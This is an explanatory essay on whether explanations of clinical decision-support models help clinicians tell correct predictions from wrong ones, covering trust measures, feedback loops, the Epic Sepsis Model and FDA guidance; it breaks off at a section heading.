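# Whether Explanations Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in Decision-Support Models They Cannot Check

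## What clinicians' trust is and how its match with accuracy is measured

A triage nurse in an emergency department decides how urgently each arriving patient needs care. Suppose a 67-year-old woman comes in with abdominal pain, a pulse of 104 and a systolic blood pressure of 98, and the nurse would place her in the middle urgency category. The nurse's software estimates a 31% chance that the patient will need intensive care within 24 hours, which is high enough for it to recommend a more urgent category. The nurse cannot establish in the few minutes she has whether the recommendation is right, so she has to decide how far to trust it.

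The software in this example is a decision-support model, which gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) dates the first rule-based versions of this software to the late 1950s. A clinician could trace their logic step by step. Current models learn statistical patterns from large sets of patient records, and *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) notes that these patterns are often hard to interpret. Developers have responded by adding explanations, meaning anything shown with an output to say why the model gave it. They hope that a nurse who sees the reasons will follow the model when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

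### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. The most common method, SHAP, starts with the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that average and the patient's prediction among the inputs. To find the share of one input, such as blood pressure, SHAP calculates how much the prediction changes when that input is added to those already included, then averages the change over every order in which the inputs could be added. If the average prediction is 6%, the nurse might see that low blood pressure added 12 percentage points, age 8 and pulse 5, for a total of 31%. Gambetti and colleagues describe MyRiskSurgery, which estimates the risk of complications after an operation and shows physicians the three features that contributed most.

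For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced the model's output. A radiologist might see the word "pneumonia" beside a chest X-ray with the lower left lung coloured red.

An explanation by similar cases shows past patients alongside the present one, such as four patients of comparable age, pulse and blood pressure, three of whom went to intensive care. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, for instance that the model would have recommended the middle category if the systolic pressure had been 115. A written rationale is a prose explanation produced by a language model, such as "An older patient with low blood pressure and a fast pulse may be in early shock." An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the model's output, and that sentence could be medically sound without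 being faithful. Fluency alone can also persuade readers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people believed plausible long explanations without closely examining their accuracy or logic.

Each of these examples is a local explanation, because it concerns a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example that age and blood pressure carry the most weight across all patients. Since a global explanation is the same for every patient, it can help with one case only if the nurse notices something about the patient that makes the model's general weighting unsuitable. An explanation's content is separate from its format, so a designer can present the same SHAP scores as a bar chart, a table or a sentence.

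### Trustworthiness, stated trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for describing clinicians' trust comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviewed that research because some people relied on automation too much and others too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

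Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. The nurse is uncertain because she does not know whether the patient will deteriorate, and vulnerable because following the wrong judgement will harm the patient.

Trustworthiness is a property of the model. Lee and See use the word to mean the automation's capability, which for a risk score is roughly how often it is right about the kind of patients the hospital treats. A persuasive explanation can change how a nurse feels about the score without changing the score's trustworthiness.

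Stated trust is what the nurse reports on a rating scale, and reliance is whether she accepts the output, rejects it or moves her own judgement towards it. Lee and See connect the two using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances such as workload, self-confidence and lack of time often affect reliance separately from trust. A nurse may trust the score but leave the patient in the middle category because every bed is full, or distrust it but follow it because hospital policy requires a written reason for every override.

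Ratings are therefore a weak substitute for observed decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their reliance on the system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Studies also use the word "trust" differently. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, which is closer to an intention than to Lee and See's attitude, though it also distinguishes trust from acting on advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that some researchers call the acceptance of advice "demonstrated trust". When a study reports that an explanation raised trust, readers have to check whether the study measured participants' questionnaire answers or their decisions.

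Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information on which people base trust: what the automation has achieved (performance), how it works (process), and why its designers built it (purpose). Explanations of a prediction mostly supply process information, and Lee and See note that trust based on process is trust in the agent, not in its specific actions. If that holds for clinicians, an explanation could easily raise the nurse's opinion of the model in general without helping her with the patient in front of her.

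### Overall calibration and case-by-case discrimination

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also define temporal specificity as the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability instead of the long-run average. Applied to single predictions, these ideas distinguish overall calibration from case-by-case discrimination. Overall calibration is the match between a clinician's general level of trust and the model's overall accuracy. Case-by-case discrimination means trusting or accepting correct outputs more than incorrect ones.

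A clinician's general trust can match a model's accuracy even if she can't tell its right outputs from its wrong ones, and vice versa. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a nurse says she expects it to be right about 80% of the time and accepts 80 of its outputs. Her general trust matches its accuracy. But if she accepts 64 of the 80 right outputs and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, she has accepted both at the same rate, 80%, which is no better than choosing at random. A colleague expects the same model to be right only half the time, and accepts 48 of the 80 right outputs (60%) and 2 of the 20 wrong ones (10%). Her general trust is well below the model's accuracy, but she is far better than the nurse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

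Good discrimination does not guarantee good results either. If every case is a yes-or-no question, so that rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer, the well-calibrated nurse finishes with 68 right answers and her discriminating colleague with 66. Accepting every output would have given 80. The colleague falls short of that because she rejects more right outputs than wrong ones.

Whether a person can do better than always accepting a model's advice depends on the kind of errors the model makes. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish random errors, which follow no identifiable pattern, from systematic ones. If all errors are random, the best policy is always to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the model. Judging each case separately helps only when some errors are systematic and the person can recognise them. An explanation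 can therefore help a clinician tell correct advice from incorrect advice only if it gives some sign of when a systematic error is likely.

### The measures

**Trust scales.** Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." The answers were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha = 0.89). Participants gave these ratings once, after finishing all their cases. A single rating cannot show whether they trusted right outputs more than wrong ones, so it can only help assess overall calibration. Even that is difficult, because no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to 80% accuracy.

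The experiment shows why trust ratings are hard to compare with accuracy. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with help from a model that was 86% accurate. To study responses to errors, the researchers selected equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so the model was right half the time in the experiment. Participants who saw no explanations gave it an average trust rating of 4.45. Nobody can say whether that is too high or too low for a model at either accuracy. To study discrimination through ratings, researchers must collect a rating after every output and compare average trust in right outputs with average trust in wrong ones.

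**Acceptance rates.** These need a record of decisions and a standard of truth:

acceptance of right outputs = right outputs accepted / all right outputs

acceptance of wrong outputs = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

Accepting wrong outputs is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs measures discrimination. It is zero for the well-calibrated nurse above and 50 percentage points for her colleague.

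Researchers must first define what makes a risk score correct. A good outcome doesn't show that a predicted risk of 31% was wrong, since about seven in ten patients with that risk should do well. Researchers therefore use a cut-off to turn the score into a recommendation, such as "urgent" above 20%, and check the recommendation against the patient's outcome or an expert panel's verdict.

Measures of trust should also include how clinicians respond to low scores. Karraz and Shahin propose the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to take a low score, or the absence of an alert, as positive evidence that the patient is safe. A nurse who accepts such an output may do nothing, leaving no record of her reliance. Karraz and Shahin have not tested this hypothesis, but a study that logged only responses to alerts would miss this kind of acceptance.

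**Weight of advice.** When the answer is a number, acceptance comes in degrees:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the nurse first estimates the risk at 15%, sees the model's 31% and settles on 23%, the weight of advice is (23 − 15) / (31 − 15) = 0.5, meaning that she moved half the distance to the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it is erratic when the two are close. The formula doesn't account for whether the advice was correct. An explanation that raises the average weight has made the model more influential, which is good or bad depending on what the model advised. To assess calibration, researchers have to compute the weight separately for good and bad advice.

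**Appropriate-reliance ratios.** Acceptance rates have a weakness that Schemmer and colleagues set out to repair. A nurse who had already chosen "urgent" before she saw the output "urgent" counts as accepting it, although she may have relied on nothing but her own judgement. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for the person's own answer first, then show the advice, then ask for a final answer. With right and wrong possible at each of the three stages, there are eight combinations. They set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, and build two ratios from the rest:

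relative AI reliance = cases in which the person was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched to it / all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person was right, the advice was wrong and the person held firm / all cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Reporting both matters because one can improve while the other stays flat or falls. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting the words that influenced the model raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples produced higher relative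 AI reliance than feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

The ratios are hard to collect because they require the correct answer and the clinician's initial answer for every case. Having to answer before seeing the model's score may also change how a clinician uses it. The ratios also leave out every case in which the clinician and the model agree, including those in which both are wrong, which can also harm patients.

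Experiments differ in how they measure appropriate reliance. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance, 8 underreliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22, so these measures have mostly been used outside clinics.

### The interaction test

An explanation can change trust in the same direction for every output. If trust rises across the board, the explanation has persuaded; if it falls across the board, the explanation has dissuaded. Statisticians call this a main effect. Better calibration to individual outputs requires an interaction between explanation and correctness, which means that the effect of the explanation must depend on whether the output is right. In terms of acceptance rates, the quantity to examine is

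(change in acceptance of right outputs) − (change in acceptance of wrong outputs)

where each change is the rate with explanations minus the rate without them. A positive result means better discrimination. The same subtraction works for trust ratings made after each output.

A hypothetical example shows why a simpler measure would not be enough. A clinician answers 100 yes-or-no questions with help from a model that is right on 80 of them.

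| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 72 (90%) | 78 (97.5%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 16 (80%) | 19 (95%) |
| Gap between acceptance rates | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| Final answers right, of 100 | 72 + 4 = 76 | 78 + 1 = 79 |

The clinician became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, even though her final accuracy rose by three answers. Her acceptance of right outputs rose by 7.5 points and her acceptance of wrong ones by 15, so the interaction is −7.5. If a study reported only accuracy, the explanations would look like a success. Accuracy improved because right outputs outnumber wrong ones four to one. With a model this good, almost anything that makes her accept more outputs will raise accuracy, and accepting everything would have produced 80 right answers.

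The gain also depends on the model staying that accurate. If the hospital moves the model to a new group of patients, for whom it is right only half the time, and the clinician keeps the same acceptance rates, she would get 55 answers right in 100 without explanations and about 51 with them. At those acceptance rates, these explanations lower her accuracy whenever the model is right in fewer than two thirds of cases.

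The clinician's first answers show which outputs changed her answer and which she already agreed with. Suppose that on her own she was right in 60 of the 80 cases the model got right and in 10 of the 20 it got wrong, and that she never abandoned an answer the model confirmed. Then 60 of the 72 correct outputs she accepted without explanations matched her first answers. In the 20 cases where she was wrong and the model was right, she switched to the model's answer 12 times without explanations and 18 times with them, so relative AI reliance rises from 60% to 90%. In the 10 cases where she was right and the model was wrong, she kept her own answer 4 times without explanations and once with them, so relative self-reliance falls from 40% to 10%.

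The size of an interaction depends on the scale. Researchers often analyse acceptance with logistic regression, which uses odds, the ratio of acceptances to rejections. In the table, the odds of accepting a right output rise from 9 to 39, a factor of 4.3, and the odds of accepting a wrong one rise from 4 to 19, a factor of 4.75. Discrimination therefore falls sharply in percentage points but only slightly in odds. Neither scale shows an improvement here, but in other data one scale can show an improvement where the other does not, when acceptance is already so high that it has little room to rise. Researchers should therefore report which scale they used.

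*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) applied this test to natural-language explanations for advice from a model that combines several kinds of data. Explanations raised appropriate reliance, here following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, their effect on following the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice (p = 0.387), and participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. The result does not rule out that benefit either, because the estimated interaction between explanations and the correctness of advice was 0.143 on the logistic scale, with a standard error of 0.165, which leaves room for a modest effect in either direction. Interactions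 generally take far more data to detect than main effects, and an experiment with a realistic share of errors contains few cases of wrong advice.

Clinical research has often examined only the main effect. In their discussion of "trust without calibration", Karraz and Shahin argue that the literature on clinicians and AI treats more trust as better. They say researchers look for ways to increase trust when clinicians reject a model and patients do worse, but turn to the algorithm's accuracy when clinicians accept its errors. Researchers rarely analyze too much trust and too little trust together. This criticism is based on a conceptual review of 52 publications chosen for their relevance to Karraz and Shahin's own framework, so it gives no count of how many studies make the mistake. It does fit how researchers describe the field. Gambetti and colleagues, for example, introduce explainable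 AI as a means to enhance "transparency, trust, and clinical adoption". By that standard, an increase in trust would be progress regardless of what the model had recommended.

Some clinical experiments have the design that the test needs. In one by Naiseh and colleagues (2023), summarised by Lu in *Clinical decision support*, medical professionals confirmed or rejected prescriptions in a mock-up of the kind of software they use at work. The model's recommendation came with a local, example-based, counterfactual or global explanation, or with none. Trust was self-reported, but because participants saw both correct and incorrect recommendations, the researchers could test whether each kind of explanation raised trust more when the model was right.

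## Why clinicians often cannot check whether a model is right

Researchers who test decision-support models in experiments know which recommendations are wrong because they prepared the cases, but a clinician at work doesn't know this in advance. She may find out before she acts, weeks afterwards, or never, depending on what the model predicts and how much time she has.

### A scale of checkability

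A clinician can check some model outputs by looking. If a model marks a fracture on a wrist X-ray, a doctor who can read the film can look at the marked spot and see whether the bone is broken. The output "no fracture" is harder to check because she has to search the whole image, much as she would without the model.

Clinicians can check other outputs with some effort. If a model predicts that a breathless patient may have a blood clot in the lungs, a CT scan can usually confirm or rule it out within hours. Checking a warning that a new prescription will interact with a drug the patient already takes requires a chart review and perhaps a call to the pharmacy. These checks take time and money, and the scan exposes the patient to radiation, so clinicians cannot run them for every output. If a doctor has five minutes to decide, an output that takes an hour to check is uncheckable, meaning that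 she cannot independently establish whether it is correct before she acts.

A prediction that a patient will die within 30 days cannot be checked until the patient dies or the 30 days pass. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* treats this delay as a problem for hospitals that monitor their models, and suggests testing a 30-day survival model against 5-day survival to detect failures sooner. That may help the hospital, but a doctor deciding today has neither result. Even after 30 days, one patient's outcome cannot show whether the predicted probability was accurate. Checking that requires a group of patients. If 200 patients each have a predicted risk of 10%, about 20 of them should die within 30 days.

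Clinicians can never check what would have happened to a patient under another treatment. British general practitioners use QRISK, a model of cardiovascular risk, to decide whether to offer a statin, usually when the risk within ten years is at least 10%. If a patient with a 12% risk takes the statin and has no heart attack, nobody can find out whether he would have had one without it. *Making predictions under interventions* points out that models of this kind do not show how a treatment will change the individual's risk. *From algorithms to action* argues that a model can predict outcomes accurately in a prospective study and still be of unknown value for choosing treatments, and that larger datasets do not change this. A randomised trial can show which treatment is better on average, but not what the other treatment would have done for one patient.

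A triage recommendation often combines claims that differ in how easily they can be checked. When the software estimates a 31% chance of intensive care within 24 hours and recommends a more urgent category, the nurse can find out the next day whether the patient went to intensive care, but not whether seeing the patient sooner made a difference.

### What keeps clinicians from learning by experience

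A nurse who cannot check an output before acting might still learn over several months how far to trust the model. To do so, she would have to find out what happened to her patients, match each outcome to the output she saw, and know that her own actions had not changed the outcome.

Delay makes it hard for a triage nurse to check a model's score against what happened to the patient. If she sees 20 patients a shift and works 15 shifts a month, she will have triaged about 300 others by the time one patient's 30-day outcome is available. Someone else often sees the earlier outcomes. For example, a patient may deteriorate on a ward at three in the morning, after the nurse has gone home, and be treated by a doctor who never saw the triage score. Unless the nurse opens the record later or the hospital sends her the result, she learns nothing from the case. She is also more likely to hear about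 a disaster than about a patient who went home well, so the outcomes she hears about are a skewed sample.

Treatment can also make a correct alarm look false. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians see a high score and give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. Anyone who compares the prediction with the outcome will count an error. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that clinicians may then lose trust in the model and stop using it, even though it helps their patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a warning of hospital readmission prompts follow-up care that prevents the readmission.

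Effective treatment can make a model's alarms look much less accurate than they were. In a hypothetical ward, 100 patients trigger an alarm, and 40 of them would develop low blood pressure if nobody intervened. Treatment prevents 24 of those cases, so the staff see only 16. The alarms were right 40% of the time but appear to have been right 16% of the time. The other 84 patients stayed well, and the staff cannot tell the 24 who were helped by treatment from the 60 who would have stayed well without it.

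Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction for this:

true share of alarms that are right = observed share + (events the model prevented, per patient) / (share of patients with an alarm)

On the hypothetical ward, this gives 0.16 + 0.024 / 0.10 = 0.40. In one of their simulations, the model's accuracy stayed constant while the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points. As a result, the observed share of correct alarms was off by about 65%, and the observed share of cases caught by about 40%. The correction recovered the true values, but it needs a good estimate of how many events the treatment prevents. That estimate assumes the analyst has accounted for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients, which nobody can test. A hospital's statisticians could attempt the correction, but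 a nurse could not make it from her own experience.

Conversely, a wrong prediction can look correct when it leads clinicians to withhold treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The team does not offer ECMO, the patient dies, and the prediction looks correct. After the developers retrain the model on such deaths, its estimate for similar patients falls to 0%. Clinicians who saw this would have reason to trust the model more, even though some of those patients might have survived with treatment.

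Hospitals also lack outcomes for patients whom nobody tested or admitted, a problem that affects even large studies of sepsis models. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis, the study counted that patient as without sepsis, so a low score from the model counted as correct and an alert counted as a false alarm. The researchers note that alerts could also inflate accuracy by prompting clinicians to order the tests and drugs that define a case. They found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the hospitals adopted the new model, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

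What clinicians do learn about a model can go out of date. The four health systems in that study switched from an older sepsis model to a newer one and changed nothing else about how staff worked with the alerts, so a nurse's experience with the old alerts was a poor guide to the new ones. Experience may not transfer between hospitals either. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to set the new model's alarm at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A score of 30 would then set off the alarm at Michigan but not at Emory. Balcarcel and colleagues add that patients and medical practice change over time, so a model can become less accurate even if nobody alters it.

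### How many cases it takes

Even a clinician who learned every outcome would need many cases to judge a model. Suppose a developer claims that a model is 90% accurate, but its real accuracy is 80%. If the claim were true, the clinician would expect about 18 correct answers in 20 cases. A model with 80% accuracy has about a one in five chance of getting at least 18 right, so she could easily miss the difference after 20 cases.

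Statisticians usually set two standards for such a comparison. If the model really is 90% accurate, the test should wrongly reject that claim no more than 5% of the time (a two-sided 5% test). If the accuracy is really 80%, the test should detect the shortfall 80% of the time (80% power). The standard approximation for the number of cases is

n = [1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86

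where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the two standards. A smaller shortfall takes many more cases. To tell 85% from 90%, she would need about 316.

Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for rare conditions. If 5% of patients have a condition, a model that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate but misses every case. Clinicians need to know the model's sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it identifies. Only patients with the condition count towards sensitivity, so distinguishing a claimed sensitivity of 90% from a true one of 80% takes 86 of them, or about 1,720 patients in all (86 / 0.05). A nurse who sees 20 patients a shift would need 86 shifts to see that many, and would also need a reliable outcome for each patient and a model that did not change in the meantime. Wong, Currey and colleagues found sepsis in 3.3% of hospital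 encounters, and at that rate the test would take about 2,600 patients.

These figures concern only the model's average performance, so they help only with the clinician's overall calibration. To tell which individual predictions to trust, she would have to learn where the errors fall. Suppose she suspects that the model does worse in patients over 80, who make up a tenth of those she sees. To test its accuracy in that group she needs 86 cases from it, which means seeing 860 patients. To test its sensitivity to a condition that affects 5% of patients over 80, she would have to see 17,200.

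### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of a hospital model whose weaknesses emerged late. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model, released in 2018, scored each patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had adequately tested it.

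Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published such a test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of them with sepsis. They mainly measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

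At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alarms in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so about 12% of the patients with an alarm had sepsis. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to most of those 843. Only 183 were treated late, and the alarm might have helped them.

Much of the gap between 0.83 and 0.63 came from different definitions of sepsis, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use,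 and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. A bedside clinician could not have learned any of this from the scores on her screen.

Results for the first version also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it in 227,091 encounters at four health systems from 2023 to 2025, and ran the first version in the background for comparison.

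| | First version, Michigan, 2018–19 | First version, four systems, 2023–25 | Second version, four systems, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% (set by the researchers) | 60% (set by the researchers) |
| Patients with an alarm who had sepsis | 12% | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site, but a clinician might not have noticed. At the University of Michigan, it caught 60% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% for the first version in the 2021 study. Yet the share of patients with an alarm who had sepsis was nearly the same, at 13% for the second version and 12% for the first. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how little a clinician can infer from alarms alone. She can see that most alarms are false, which is normal for a rare condition, but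 no alarm sounds when the model misses a case.

The published figures also overstate how useful a single score is to a nurse. They count the model as correct if any score crossed the threshold before the patient developed sepsis, even days before, but a nurse looking at one high score wants to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. When Wong, Currey and colleagues judged every score separately, only 2% to 4% of those above the threshold came within four hours of the onset of sepsis. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition in their first hour, before the hospital had the blood count the model needs, so they had no reliable score.

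By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

### The legal test of independent review

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became US law in December 2016, excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device because clinicians are supposed to be able to review it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets the exclusion. The software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic and monitoring equipment. It must work with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also be intended to let the professional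 "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA recommends that, to meet this last criterion, developers state whom the software is for, what inputs it uses, how they built and tested it, and which patients the data came from. It also recommends that the output mention anything unusual about the case, such as a missing test result. In one of the agency's examples, a tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the doctor has plenty of time, but the tool fails the criterion because the developer has not adequately disclosed which inputs it uses, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

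The FDA treats software for urgent decisions, such as an alarm for sepsis or stroke, as a device however much the developer discloses. It reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also says urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no alert prompted them. Some clinical evidence supports this concern. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, one of which put clinicians under time pressure. Their diagnoses got worse when they worked without a model. Clinicians who had a model relied on it enough to do as well as colleagues with no time limit. This reliance helped in the experiment, but it would be harmful with a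 model that was often wrong.

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) objects that the agency still does not define "time-critical". The National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care settings. The FDA's examples settle some cases. A tool that predicts cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking and similar information can escape enforcement, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. Other examples support the critics. For instance, the agency calls a tool that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure time-critical without giving a time frame.

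Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA did not seek public comment on the revisions, which they call unusual for changes of this size. They also note that the FDA's commissioner presented the revisions as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), expects more products to reach the market without FDA review. Singh, by contrast, argued after the 2021 study of Epic's model that clinical software needed more regulatory oversight.

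A more basic difficulty is that a doctor may understand the basis of a recommendation, including the model's inputs, logic and test results, and still have no way to tell that it is wrong for the patient in front of her. Most of what the FDA asks developers to disclose concerns the model's general quality, which helps clinicians judge how much to trust it overall. The notes on missing or unexpected data bear more directly on the individual case, and whether an explanation of the output can do more is a separate question. Jackson and colleagues conclude that clinicians at all levels of experience may fail to identify incorrect advice, although in two of the studies they reviewed, clinicians agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones.

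The FDA's approach also sorts software more by urgency than by whether clinicians can check it. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules on a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if the tool uses ordinary clinical information and published evidence. The transplant team cannot check that estimate for months, whereas a ward team often learns within a day or two whether a patient with a sepsis alarm was seriously ill. The agency can reply that the transplant team has time to read the evidence, consult colleagues and talk to the patient before surgery. Those steps make the team less dependent on the estimate, but the team still cannot check it when they decide.

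## What an explanation can reveal about whether a prediction is right

A transplant team that cannot check a model's estimate can still read the reasons given with it. Those reasons help the team judge that estimate only if they tend to look different when the model is right than when it is wrong. If nearly every output comes with sensible reasons, the team learns almost nothing about an estimate's accuracy by reading them.

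### How far a plausible explanation should move a clinician

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on this. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a clinician finds its explanations plausible in 90% of the cases it gets right and 80% of the cases it gets wrong. When she sees a plausible explanation, the chance that the model is right is

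(0.90 × 0.80) / (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.72 / 0.88 ≈ 82%

She started at 80%, so the explanation should barely change her confidence. If she found explanations plausible in only 30% of the wrong cases, the second term in the denominator would fall from 0.16 to 0.06, and her confidence should rise to about 92%.

| | Explanations look similar for right and wrong outputs | Explanations look different |
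|---|---|---|
| Plausible when the model is right | 90% | 90% |
| Plausible when the model is wrong | 80% | 30% |
| Chance that the model is right after a plausible explanation | 82% | 92% |
| Chance that the model is right after an implausible explanation | 67% | 36% |
| Right answers to 100 yes-or-no questions if she rejects every output with an implausible explanation | 76 | 86 |

Accepting every output would give her 80 right answers. When explanations look similar for right and wrong outputs, she gets fewer right by acting on them, because an output with an implausible explanation still has a 67% chance of being right. Rejecting these outputs helps only if implausible explanations are more than four times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they must be more than 19 times as common. Weaker evidence may justify a milder response,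 such as ordering a test or asking a colleague.

Making explanations more persuasive does not help clinicians tell right predictions from wrong ones. If they found 99% of explanations plausible, whether the prediction was right or wrong, a plausible explanation would leave the chance that the prediction is right at 80%, though it might still raise their trust. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, cites experiments in which people believed they understood a system, and became overconfident, even when its explanations contained no useful information. He also points out that the usual explanation presents only evidence for the recommendation and against the alternatives. A clinician reading such an explanation will therefore see an argument for the recommendation whether it is right or wrong.

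Some errors don't show up in any explanation. Feature attributions depend on the model and the patient's recorded data, so patients with identical data get the same attributions, apart from random variation in some methods. If 100 patients share the triage nurse's 31% score and every recorded detail, about 31 of them will go to intensive care, but the nurse will see the same reasons for all 100. To tell which patients will go, she needs something the model lacks, such as knowledge of medicine or of the patient.

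Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make a similar point with two loan applicants with identical records, one of whom repays while the other defaults. They object to calling reliance on the model's advice appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They would judge reliance by whether a person follows the model when it can be expected to do better than her. By that standard, a nurse can be right to follow an output that turns out to be wrong.

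### Wrong inputs, irrelevant cues and cheaper checks

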